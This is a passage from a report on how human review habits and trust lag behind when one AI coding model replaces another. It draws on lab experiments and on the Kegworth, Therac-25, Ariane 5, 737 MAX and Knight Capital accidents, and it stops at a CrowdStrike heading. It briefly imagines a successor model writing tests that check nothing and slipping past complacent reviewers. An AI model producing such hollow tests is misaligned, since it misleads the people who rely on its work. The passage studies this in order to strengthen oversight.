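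Egidi and Narduzzo, in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, tested what happens when the task does change. In the first 15 hands, one group of pairs received deals that favored the first strategy, and another group received deals that favored the second. Then everyone played the same 27 random deals. Of the 58 pairs in their breakdown, 27 kept almost entirely to the strategy they had learned in training, even when the other was faster. Among these, the 12 pairs trained on the first strategy used it in an average of 92% of the later hands, compared with 14% for the 15 pairs trained on the second.

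The other 31 pairs explored further. Eleven learned to use both strategies and switch roles smoothly. In eight, only one partner discovered the second strategy, and the partners coordinated badly. The remaining 12 adopted a roundabout style in which a player first offered the partner a useful card.

Pairs were much more flexible when their early deals had not favored one strategy. Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the original game with 32 pairs, who played 40 hands each. Egidi and Narduzzo reanalyzed those games and found that only a few pairs stuck to one strategy, while most used both, each about as often as the deals favored it. This suggests that the one-sided training made the later players rigid, and a team that has spent a year with a single coding model has also had one-sided training.

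It is less clear whether the rigid pairs lost much. The two training groups needed about the same number of moves on average, around 165 for the 27 hands, but each group contained both rigid and flexible pairs, so this comparison can't show whether the rigid ones needed more. Egidi and Narduzzo point out that trying to be flexible has its own drawback, because partners who half know two strategies can misread each other's moves, a problem that partners who always use one strategy avoid. The clinic team could have the same problem if one reviewer stopped studying date code because the successor handles it well, while a colleague still relied on that reviewer to catch date errors.

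People also keep routines when they work alone. In *Has The World Changed?*, participants repeatedly chose among four decks of cards and learned to prefer one. When the payoffs changed, they tended strongly to keep choosing it despite bad results. Sitting beside another person who mostly chose correctly weakened this tendency. In *Routine Problem Solving in Groups*, Reimer, Opwis and Bornstein taught people a procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and then gave them related puzzles that the procedure didn't directly fit. People showed *negative transfer*, which means they applied the old procedure where it was inappropriate.

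A well-informed neighbor can have the opposite effect to the one in Biswas's simulation, where people stopped checking answers after seeing colleagues accept them unchecked. If one developer notices bad tests from the successor and reads them closely, others may start doing the same. But that developer has to be right most of the time, and the others have to see what the developer is doing. Neither is guaranteed when people review code alone.

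### Trust that lags behind performance

People who supervise a machine have to adjust to it, much as the card players had to adjust to a new set of deals. In a 1992 study, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant, choosing between automatic and manual control of its pumps. The plant sometimes developed faults, and after each run the operators rated how much they trusted it. Trust fell after a fault and then recovered gradually.

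Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series equation, which predicts a quantity partly from its own earlier value. With simplified symbols, it has this form:

T(t) = aT(t−1) + b₁P(t) + b₂P(t−1) + c₁F(t) + c₂F(t−1) + e(t)

T(t) is the operator's trust after run *t*, P is how well the plant performed, F is the size of any fault, and e is random variation. The other letters are weights estimated from the data. The first term produces *trust inertia*, the tendency of trust to lag behind the machine's behavior. Past trust would have no direct influence if *a* were zero, and it lasts longer the closer *a* is to 1.

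If *a* is 0.6 and we ignore the terms for the previous run, the operator's trust adjusts gradually to a permanent drop in the machine's performance. Trust covers 40% of the distance to the level that fits the new performance after one run, 78% after three, and 92% after five. The value 0.6 is only an illustration, and a larger weight would make the lag longer.

If trust works this way across a replacement, people start out trusting the successor as much as they trusted the predecessor, which may be too much or too little. They then adjust each time they observe the quality of a piece of its work, so the lag depends on the number of observations rather than on elapsed time. At the rate in this illustration, someone who closely reads ten test files a day could catch up within a day, while someone who reads one a month would take about half a year.

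Lee and Moray's operators worked with the same plant throughout, though. People who know they have a new model might deliberately start with less trust, or they might start with more if they assume, as Hatherley suggests, that newer means better. The equation describes gradual change and doesn't predict how people react to being told that the model is new.

The operators' ratings also measured only their trust in a machine, not how closely they checked it. A developer who says they trust a new model less may keep skimming its tests because a deadline is close. The experiments on missed failures measure checking directly.

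### Missed failures in a steady machine

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers three tasks at once on a simplified flight simulator. The volunteers kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sometimes the automation missed a malfunction, and the volunteers were supposed to notice and fix it.

The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with constant reliability caught 33% of the automation's failures, while those with variable reliability caught 82%. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and complacency largely disappeared. Complacency in this setting therefore depended on people having other work to do, which reviewers nearly always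 have.

A team that has used one model for a year resembles the group with constant automation. Its members have settled on how much attention the model needs, and they have other work, so they may be poorly prepared to notice a new kind of fault when the model is replaced. By the same reasoning, a team that changes models every few weeks could be more alert, since it never gets used to a steady level of reliability. This is speculative, because the volunteers with variable automation watched the same gauges for the same kinds of failure throughout, while a new model can fail in places where nobody is looking.

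People also miss faults simply because the faults are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered images, a task designed to resemble airport baggage screening. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and other colleagues attributed this *low-prevalence effect* mostly to people becoming less willing to report a target, and less to their becoming worse at seeing one.

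If the successor model makes fewer mistakes, reviewers will see fewer and may miss a larger share of those that remain. But Wolfe's figures don't suggest that this alone would cancel out the improvement. If the share of faulty items falls from 10% to 1%, the number that people miss falls from 1.6 per hundred items to 0.3. The share missed nearly doubles, but there are only a tenth as many faults to miss. In the earlier calculation of how a better model can let more faults through, the catch rate had to fall much further than this for a given improvement.

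Rarity could still do harm when combined with other changes. The people searching for tools knew what a tool looked like, but reviewers of a successor model's work may have to find faults that are both rarer and unfamiliar. They may also read faster because the model has a good reputation. None of these experiments combined all three conditions, so nobody knows whether the effects add up.

Researchers also disagree about how far the effect depends on the laboratory task. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff found that people often realized their mistake just after pressing the wrong key, and that the effect largely vanished in their task when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group found it more persistent in its own, harder searches. A code reviewer can usually go back to a change a minute later, but someone who approves an agent's request to run a command may not be able to undo the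 result. One possible remedy is to add known faults to the stream of work, though this is easier to judge alongside other ways of resetting oversight.

### A better AI and a worse team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) updated an AI system while people were using it, which none of the studies above did. In their game, a worker on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, decides whether boxes on an assembly line are defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The worker can accept it or choose "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents.

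Marvin starts out right 80% of the time. A worker who always accepts Marvin's answers will break even, because 80 correct answers earn $3.20 and 20 wrong ones lose $3.20. To make money, the worker has to learn which boxes Marvin gets wrong, which might be every box that is both blue and square. The correct labels are random, so workers can't learn to label the boxes themselves, only when to trust Marvin.

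After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. One group of workers got a *compatible* update, meaning that it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on blue square boxes that are also small. A second group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on boxes that Marvin used to get right. A third group got an update that left the pattern of errors unchanged.

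The compatible update improved the team's results, while the incompatible one lowered them below those of teams whose Marvin had received no update. Workers then relearned the pattern, and their results stabilized again.

The game's payoffs show why this could happen. The next table is an illustration, not Bansal's data. It assumes that the worker knew exactly which 20% of boxes the old Marvin got wrong, and that the incompatible update makes errors only on other boxes.

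| Average earnings per box (illustration) | Before the update | After a compatible update | After an incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 0 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Keep following the old rule | 3.2 cents | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Learn the new rule perfectly | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

After the incompatible update, a skilled worker who sticks to the old rule earns less than someone who never learned anything about Marvin, because the worker keeps checking boxes that no longer need it. The better model adds only 0.2 cents a box even for someone who relearns perfectly, which is much less than a worker loses by not relearning.

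Bansal and colleagues measure this property with a *compatibility score*. For an old version h₁ and a new version h₂, it is:

C(h₁, h₂) = (number of cases both versions get right) ÷ (number of cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means the new version is still right wherever the old one was. In the illustration, the old Marvin is right on 80 boxes out of 100 and the new one is right on 65 of those, so the incompatible update scores about 0.81. An update from 80% to 85% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.81 to 1, so a team can't tell from the two accuracy figures which kind of update it has received.

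The score counts every new error equally, whether or not anyone would check for it. Bansal and colleagues also define an update as *locally compatible* with a person's understanding if the new version is right in every case where that person trusts the AI and the old version was right. For the clinic team, a successor with new faults in database code could be locally compatible, because developers read that code line by line, but new faults in the tests would break local compatibility.

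Ordinary training doesn't seem to protect compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions on three tasks: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would default or a hospital patient would die. The second version performed better every time, but its compatibility score, the share of the first version's correct predictions that it also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A hospital model had the lowest score.

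A developer can make a new version of a model more compatible with the old one by penalizing new errors during training. The penalty applies only to examples that the old version got right, so it doesn't encourage the new version to copy the old one's mistakes. A small penalty improved compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, and a large one reduced accuracy more. Customers who use someone else's model can't add this penalty themselves.

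Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tailored such updates to individual users by giving more weight to the kinds of cases each user sees. They imagine a doctor who specializes in facial moles and uses a diagnostic system whose update raises overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers accuracy on faces to 60%. Their method improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average, and by much more for a few users. They tested it on existing datasets, without people working with the updated systems, so the results don't show whether users would make better decisions.

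Bansal's game is now seven years old, and Marvin was a simple pattern of errors, not a language model. The score also assumes that each case has one right answer, which is often untrue of a code change or a report. The logic has still held up. People benefit from knowing an AI's weak spots, and when an update makes that knowledge out of date, the loss can outweigh the gain in accuracy. The size of the loss depends on how soon people relearn, and Marvin's users had ideal conditions for relearning because they lost 16 cents as soon as they accepted a wrong answer.

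### Showing people what an update changed

People might relearn faster if someone showed them what had changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) compared ways of showing people such changes. Their 280 participants watched a software agent move around a grid, collecting colored balls and avoiding lava. They knew how many points each ball was worth, and they corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then picked the ready-made agent that best matched their corrections and presented it as an update. Each person went through this five times.

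The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse. How participants learned about each update depended on their group:

- 69 people read a notice that the agent had changed, and they got the new version automatically.
- 62 people watched the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- 76 people watched both versions on a board chosen at random.
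- 73 people watched both versions on the board where their scores differed most.

Everyone then chose which version to keep, except the people who had only read a notice. The researchers counted a choice as correct if that version scored better on average across 18 boards.

People who saw the board with the biggest difference chose best overall. Their advantage was largest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, they made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the familiar board, which is somewhat worse than the roughly 50% expected by chance. The researchers compared only these two groups on harmful updates.

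The familiar board probably misled people who saw it because the update often did help there. Among people who only read a notice, the new version was better on the corrected board in 74% of comparisons, but across all 18 boards in only 65%. Someone could therefore watch the agent improve on the board they knew and accept a version that was worse nearly everywhere else. Seeing the familiar board did help people judge the update's effect on that board. When an update was an improvement, they judged this effect correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the most different board.

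The clinic team would face the same choice of examples. OpenAI's advice to run typical requests through both models is closer to the familiar board, although a good set of requests would cover far more than one situation. To find out which of its checks are out of date, the team would also need to test the tasks on which the two models differ most, including tasks it rarely thinks about because the old model did them well.

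Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which display worked. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw a comparison. People who saw the familiar board rated it higher for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent, even though they made worse choices about the agent in general. An organization that asks its staff whether a briefing on a new model was helpful could easily keep a less effective briefing.

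Better comparisons also seem to have helped people decide when to rely on the agent. At the end, participants could let their agent play for a bonus or play themselves. Among those who had seen the most different boards, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who didn't; the other groups showed no such difference. The group with the most different boards also let the agent play more often than the group with random boards, but its lead over the other two groups was not statistically significant.

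This is good evidence that people can adjust to an update when they see the right examples, but finding those examples was easy here. The researchers had a formula for the score, so they could run both agents on every board and pick the board with the largest gap between them. There is no such formula for a database change. A team could still look for tasks where the two models' outputs differ and ask an experienced developer to judge them, but this would take the developer's time.

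Two features of the design may have affected the results. People who only read a notice couldn't reject an update, so comparisons with them partly measure the value of having a choice. Every update also followed from the participant's own corrections, which could make people more likely to believe the update had helped. A team that receives a new model from an outside company has no such stake in it, though the person who argued for the switch might.

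### From a short game to a change of language model

None of these experiments replaced one language model with another, and their participants faced different choices from someone reviewing AI-written code. Marvin's users chose between accepting an answer and getting a perfect one for free, and Solomon's participants chose between two agents they had watched. The reviewer decides how much of a long output to read, usually has no perfect answer to fall back on, and may not learn for months whether the choice was right.

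The tasks were also short. The median participant in Solomon's study finished in about 25 minutes, and the card players had 40 minutes to play 40 hands. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. If 15 one-sided hands were enough to fix a strategy in nearly half the pairs, a year with one model might fix a review habit more firmly. But an organization has months to notice trouble after a switch, and its members, unlike the card players, can talk to one another.

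Mistakes cost participants a few cents or part of a £1 bonus. Developers who handle patient records have stronger reasons to be careful, but they also have deadlines and other duties. The flight simulator volunteers missed most of the failures only when they had other tasks. Higher stakes may not help much if people don't realize a particular file needs attention.

The participants were also individuals, pairs or groups of three or four, with no managers, written checklists or permission settings. The experiments can therefore help us judge whether a developer will keep skimming tests, but not how long an auto-approve setting will stay in place, because no participant could leave one behind.

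People who did adjust usually had feedback to correct them. Marvin's users lost money as soon as they trusted the wrong answer, and newcomers in the dark room watched the light for themselves. Quick feedback wasn't always enough, since people choosing among card decks stuck with their old favorite even while its losses were visible.

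## Accident investigations where practice from an older machine met a newer one

Unlike the people in the experiments, airlines, hospitals and space programs have manuals, training departments and regulators that can keep a habit going. When a machine in one of these organizations fails badly, investigators may spend months working out what people believed about it and where they got those beliefs. In four well-documented cases, some of the beliefs came from an earlier machine.

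### Kegworth and the distrusted gauges

On January 8, 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London for Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) established that the pilots throttled back the right engine, which was running normally, and shut it down about two minutes after the trouble began. The left engine kept running until it lost power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway. The aircraft crashed beside a motorway, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

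Each engine had a vibration gauge. Tests suggested that the left gauge reached the top of its scale within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, so it showed which engine was damaged the whole time the pilots were deciding what to do. Neither pilot remembered seeing it. The commander said he rarely looked at these gauges because he believed they were prone to false readings.

He would have been right about older gauges. They picked up vibration from many sources, including uneven runways, and often broke down. Operators removed them from several types of aircraft, including the DC-9, which the commander had flown until 1987. The newer gauges on his 737 filtered out vibration that didn't come from the engine's rotating parts. Boeing's training didn't cover this improvement or include practice using the gauge to find a fault. Ten months before the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin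 with a procedure for high vibration that relied on the gauges, and the airline gave a copy to all its 737 pilots. Only a careful reader would have inferred from the bulletin that the gauges were now worth watching.

The commander's distrust fits the definition of a stale habit well, because it came from real experience, saved effort, and relied on a fact that no longer held. How much it contributed to the crash is less clear. The first officer also missed the reading, though he had never flown a jet before the 737 and so had no old gauges to distrust. The display may have been part of the reason. A ring of small lights had replaced the long mechanical needle, and when the left gauge was at its maximum, its light sat close to a brighter number of the same color. Trimble recommended an alert to draw pilots' attention to a maximum reading.

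The commander also took the smoke as a sign of trouble in the right engine, because he thought it was coming forward from the passenger cabin and believed the cabin got most of its air from that engine. Trimble says this reasoning might have worked fairly well on other aircraft the commander had flown, but on a 737-400 the left engine also supplied some of the cabin air. The fumes were in the cockpit, and the commander didn't confirm that there was smoke in the cabin until later. Trimble doubts that this reasoning had much influence in the few seconds available. More likely, the commander accepted the judgment of the first officer, who had started to say "left" and then said "right".

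Trimble put more weight on haste. The commander gave the order to throttle back 19 seconds after the vibration started, although both pilots had been trained to identify a problem before acting. Disconnecting the automatic throttle happened to let the damaged left engine settle just as they throttled back the right one. The shuddering stopped, which convinced them that they had chosen the correct engine. Trimble thought the accident would probably not have happened without this coincidence. Three cabin attendants had seen flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots.

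The pilots had also had only a one-day course on how the 737-400 differed from the previous version, and the airline had no simulator with the new engine displays. A pilot was therefore likely to see an abnormal reading on those displays for the first time during a real engine failure. Developers are in a similar position if they don't see what a successor model's bad tests look like until a fault has reached the product because of one.

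### The Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government files. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Simulations suggest that one patient in Tyler, Texas, received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.

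AECL had helped build two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Their computers only made them more convenient to use, and both machines could work without one. They also had hardware *interlocks*, devices that physically stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state. AECL based the Therac-25's software on the Therac-6's and borrowed some routines from the Therac-20, but it left out some of the interlocks and relied on the software instead.

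The Tyler accidents happened when an operator typed "x" for X-rays, realized she needed "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The beam then came on with the wrong settings. Slow typists never triggered the fault, but this operator had become fast through long practice. The hospital's physicist had to rehearse the sequence before he could reproduce it.

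The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the Therac-20 there blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, Texas, he experimented and traced the shutdowns to that error. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

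AECL had carried over the code but not the hardware that made its faults harmless. The older machine's good safety record had depended on both. The clinic team could make a similar mistake if its sandbox had been keeping the old model's tests from reaching other systems. After a year without trouble, the developers might credit the model and loosen the sandbox for its successor. In this case, carrying over more of the old arrangement would have been safer.

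AECL's safety analysis would not have revealed the problem. In 1983 the company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and did not justify the number.

The operators had also learned to dismiss error messages. The machine stopped often, with messages such as "Malfunction 54" that the operator's manual didn't explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After most of these stops, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times in a row. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. When the machine stopped during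 the first Tyler accident, it displayed an underdose, and the operator pressed "P". The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

The Therac-25 operators' habit of proceeding after malfunctions resembles approving an AI agent's requests by reflex, but it is weaker evidence that habits carry over between machines. Leveson and Turner describe operators forming the habit on the Therac-25 itself, not on an older machine. The case does show how hundreds of harmless interruptions can lead someone to approve a dangerous one. In November 1985, a Canadian regulator asked AECL to remove the option to proceed after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three, and the regulator's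 request was still pending when the Tyler accidents happened.

An update also made hospital staff trust a machine more. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It modified its machines and told hospitals that its analysis showed they were at least 100,000 times safer. A few months later, a patient treated on a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn, which was evidence of an overdose. The staff looked into possible causes, including her heating pad. AECL told them that the machine couldn't have caused the injury, and the hospital's physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement in safety, they had not believed it could have malfunctioned.

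Leveson and Turner also blame AECL's poor follow-up of accident reports, its software practices and its unrealistic risk estimates. They acknowledge that they may have unintentionally filtered the story, and they couldn't get details of how AECL developed its software. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the public record remains incomplete.

### Ariane 5 and a limit that held for Ariane 4

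The first Ariane 5 rocket, which was uncrewed, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on June 4, 1996. An inquiry board traced the failure to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the board's report, describes how a decision that was safe for Ariane 4 led to the loss of the new rocket.

Both rockets had a unit that measured their position and movement. Its software converted some numbers into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. A larger number would cause an error, so the engineers looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, because they believed these three either couldn't get too large or had a wide safety margin. One of the three depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity.

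The reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, because the variable stayed well below the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 took a different path, and its horizontal velocity built up five times faster.

The software that failed on Ariane 5 aligned the measuring unit before launch, and its results were meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the ground crew could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change something that worked well on Ariane 4.

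The failure then took less than three seconds:

1. The variable exceeded its limit in the backup unit, and the backup shut down.
2. The active unit had identical software and shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight information.
4. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

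Shutting down a unit after any error made sense under another old assumption in the Ariane program, that failures would mostly be random hardware faults. A healthy backup can take over from a broken component, but a backup with the same software has the same design errors. A team that uses one AI model to review another's work could have this problem if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

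Levitt and March observed that a routine preserves a lesson but not the experience behind it, and something similar happened with the Ariane code. It protected four variables but did not explain why three others were left unprotected. The partners had agreed on that decision, but they recorded it among so many documents that an outside reviewer was unlikely to find the assumption about Ariane 4 and ask whether it still held.

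Testing could have exposed the mistake. The partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit under the conditions of that flight path. In 1992 the project decided to use a simulated version of the unit in its full system tests. Lions accepts that the reasons were technically valid, including the difficulty of producing precise enough test signals. But the board saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated critical equipment.

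Of the four cases, Ariane 5 has the clearest causal link between old practice and new failure. Investigators recovered both inertial reference units from the wreckage, read their memories, and reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual flight path. The Kegworth investigators could not run a comparable test, because they could not repeat the flight with a commander who trusted the vibration gauges.

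### The 737 MAX and approval as a new version

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that US regulators first certified in 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017 by amending the existing approval instead of treating it as a new type. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

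Boeing had fitted larger engines to the MAX, which changed how it handled in some situations. To compensate, the company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle at which air met the aircraft. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

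Pilots who already flew the previous version of the 737 could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator session. Boeing left the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. The company assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognize an older kind of fault, in which the tail's horizontal surface moves by itself, and would follow the existing procedure within about four seconds. In the actual emergencies, the pilots were also dealing with several other warnings, some caused by the same faulty sensor that had triggered MCAS.

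The old procedure had been reasonable for the old aircraft. MCAS made the fault harder to recognize because the tail surface moved intermittently instead of continuously. Boeing and the FAA warned airlines about the problem after the first crash, but the warning wasn't enough to prevent a second. The Ethiopian pilots switched off power to the tail surface, as the procedure required, but then couldn't move it by hand at the speed they were flying.

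The most detailed American account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), prepared by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The law firm Stewarts (2020) quotes the report's reference to "faulty assumptions about pilot responses". But carry-over was only part of the committee's explanation. Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the committee also blamed failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and serious errors in government oversight. A single sensor with that much influence would have been dangerous on an entirely new aircraft too.

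### How closely the cases resemble a change of model

Of these accidents, Kegworth most resembles a review shortcut. The commander had learned from experience to distrust vibration gauges, and he kept ignoring their readings after the equipment improved. We also know least about the habit's effect in this case, because the evidence is what he told investigators afterwards.

The 737 MAX is the closest parallel to a norm about approval. Boeing, the FAA and the airlines all expected a new version of a familiar aircraft to need less examination and retraining than a new type. Regulators of medical devices and AI systems face a related choice when they decide how far one version's approval should cover the next. Such a norm can also give a company a reason to play down differences between versions. Airlines wanted to avoid paying for simulator training, and Boeing wanted to sell them an aircraft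 that didn't require it.

Ariane 5 is mainly a case of reused code. The two shutdowns were a fraction of a second apart, too little time for anyone on the ground to notice the fault and intervene. Still, the engineers' preference for leaving working software alone was a habit of approval, and generally a sensible one, because changes can also introduce errors. The Therac-25 accidents involved both reused code and operators who approved by reflex, but the operators had learned that reflex on the Therac-25 itself.

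None of the four accidents closely matches the case of a dashboard that stays the same while a new model fails in ways the dashboard doesn't measure. The nearest is the Therac-25, which displayed too low a dose when the patient had received far too much radiation, because the beam was too intense for the machine's sensors. The Therac-25's reading was wrong, whereas the clinic team's dashboard could be accurate and still not cover the new model's faults.

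In all four cases, somebody could have described the relevant difference in advance. Boeing knew what MCAS did, and the makers of the vibration gauges knew they had improved them. On Ariane 5, engineers could have compared the expected velocity with the software's limit on paper. A company switching language models often has no specification to consult. The developer may not know that the successor writes tests that check nothing until someone reads enough of them. This makes stale habits harder to find in advance. Unlike rocket engineers, though, the clinic team can try the successor on hundreds of real tasks before relying on it.

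### Hindsight and the missing uneventful cases

People tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know about it, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. The engine maker's test data from before and after the Kegworth crash are an example. Standard tests before certification had shown no sign that the fan blades would vibrate dangerously. After the crash, two more 737-400s had similar blade failures, and new tests revealed a kind of vibration that nobody had suspected. Engineers then found faint signs of it in the earlier data. Trimble explains that they had missed the significance of those signs because they didn't know exactly what to look for. A reader who now knows which signal matters could easily conclude that the engineers had ignored a warning.

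Hindsight also affects which habits investigators find. They asked the Kegworth commander about his vibration gauges because the gauges had shown the right answer. If he had shut down the correct engine, they would not have heard his opinion of the gauges or whatever else he had learned from older aircraft. In the engineers' defense, Lions makes the related point that reviews in a program the size of Ariane 5 successfully deal with thousands of problems, and that this one was hard to spot.

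A more serious problem is that investigators choose cases by their outcome. Suppose 1,000 organizations replace a machine, and 900 keep their old checks while 100 revise them. The next table compares the results if keeping the old checks has no effect on safety and if it doubles the risk of an accident from 1% to 2%.

| Illustration | Old checks have no effect | Old checks double the risk |
|---|---|---|
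| Accidents among the 900 that kept them | 9 | 18 |
| Accidents among the 100 that revised them | 1 | 1 |
| Share of accidents involving old checks | 90% | 95% |

An investigator who studied only the accidents would find old checks in nearly all of them either way. With 10 or 19 accidents to examine, nobody could reliably tell 90% from 95%. We can learn even less about how often carry-over does harm from four famous cases that researchers picked partly because they involve older machines.

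The same records include a few cases of carry-over that ended well. The Therac-20 ran for years with the faulty software and only blew fuses, and Borger connected the fuses to the software because people had died elsewhere. On the night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They used the procedure inherited from the older 737, switching off power to the tail surface, and landed safely. Few people would have heard of that flight if the aircraft had not crashed the next day.

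Revising a check can also go wrong. AECL rethought its safety arrangements for the Therac-25 and removed the hardware that would have protected the patients. Researchers can't tell from accident investigations alone whether keeping old checks is more dangerous than changing them, because investigators have no reason to count the organizations that did either without an accident.

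## Software postmortems on trusted changes and ignored alerts

A large software company changes its systems many times a day, so its staff can't examine every change closely. They check some kinds of change much less than others, usually because those kinds have a good record. These practices are approval norms, like the clinic team's rule that a documentation change needs only one thumbs-up. When such a norm fails, the company can often use its computer logs to establish what happened to the minute, but finding out why people trusted the check is harder.

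### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
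2. In 2005 Knight moved the function that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a program that the New York Stock Exchange would open on August 1. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. From July 27 Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work.
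5. On August 1 orders with the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled them.

Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Installing code in stages can catch mistakes early, but here it probably couldn't, because there would have been no flagged orders until the exchange's program opened.

Knight did have a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had acted on them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

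Ignoring the emails at Knight looks like automation complacency, but the evidence is incomplete. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the blog Kitchen Soap, the engineer John Allspaw asks whether the system had sent such emails before and whether the recipients trusted them. If they had received harmless ones for years, ignoring them was a learned shortcut, but if the emails were new, Knight lacked an alert.

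Knight's main risk dashboard didn't help much either. It displayed the firm's positions but not the limits on them, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources.

The staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Rolling back is a common first response to a bad release. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and flagged orders were still arriving, so those servers began to malfunction too. A team that goes back to an old AI model could have a similar problem if it has already changed the permissions or instructions to suit the new one.

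Knight had reviewed its controls only a year earlier, to comply with a new market access rule. According to the SEC, the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The clinic team could make the same mistake with the alerts on its dashboard.

### CrowdStrike and the twenty-first field

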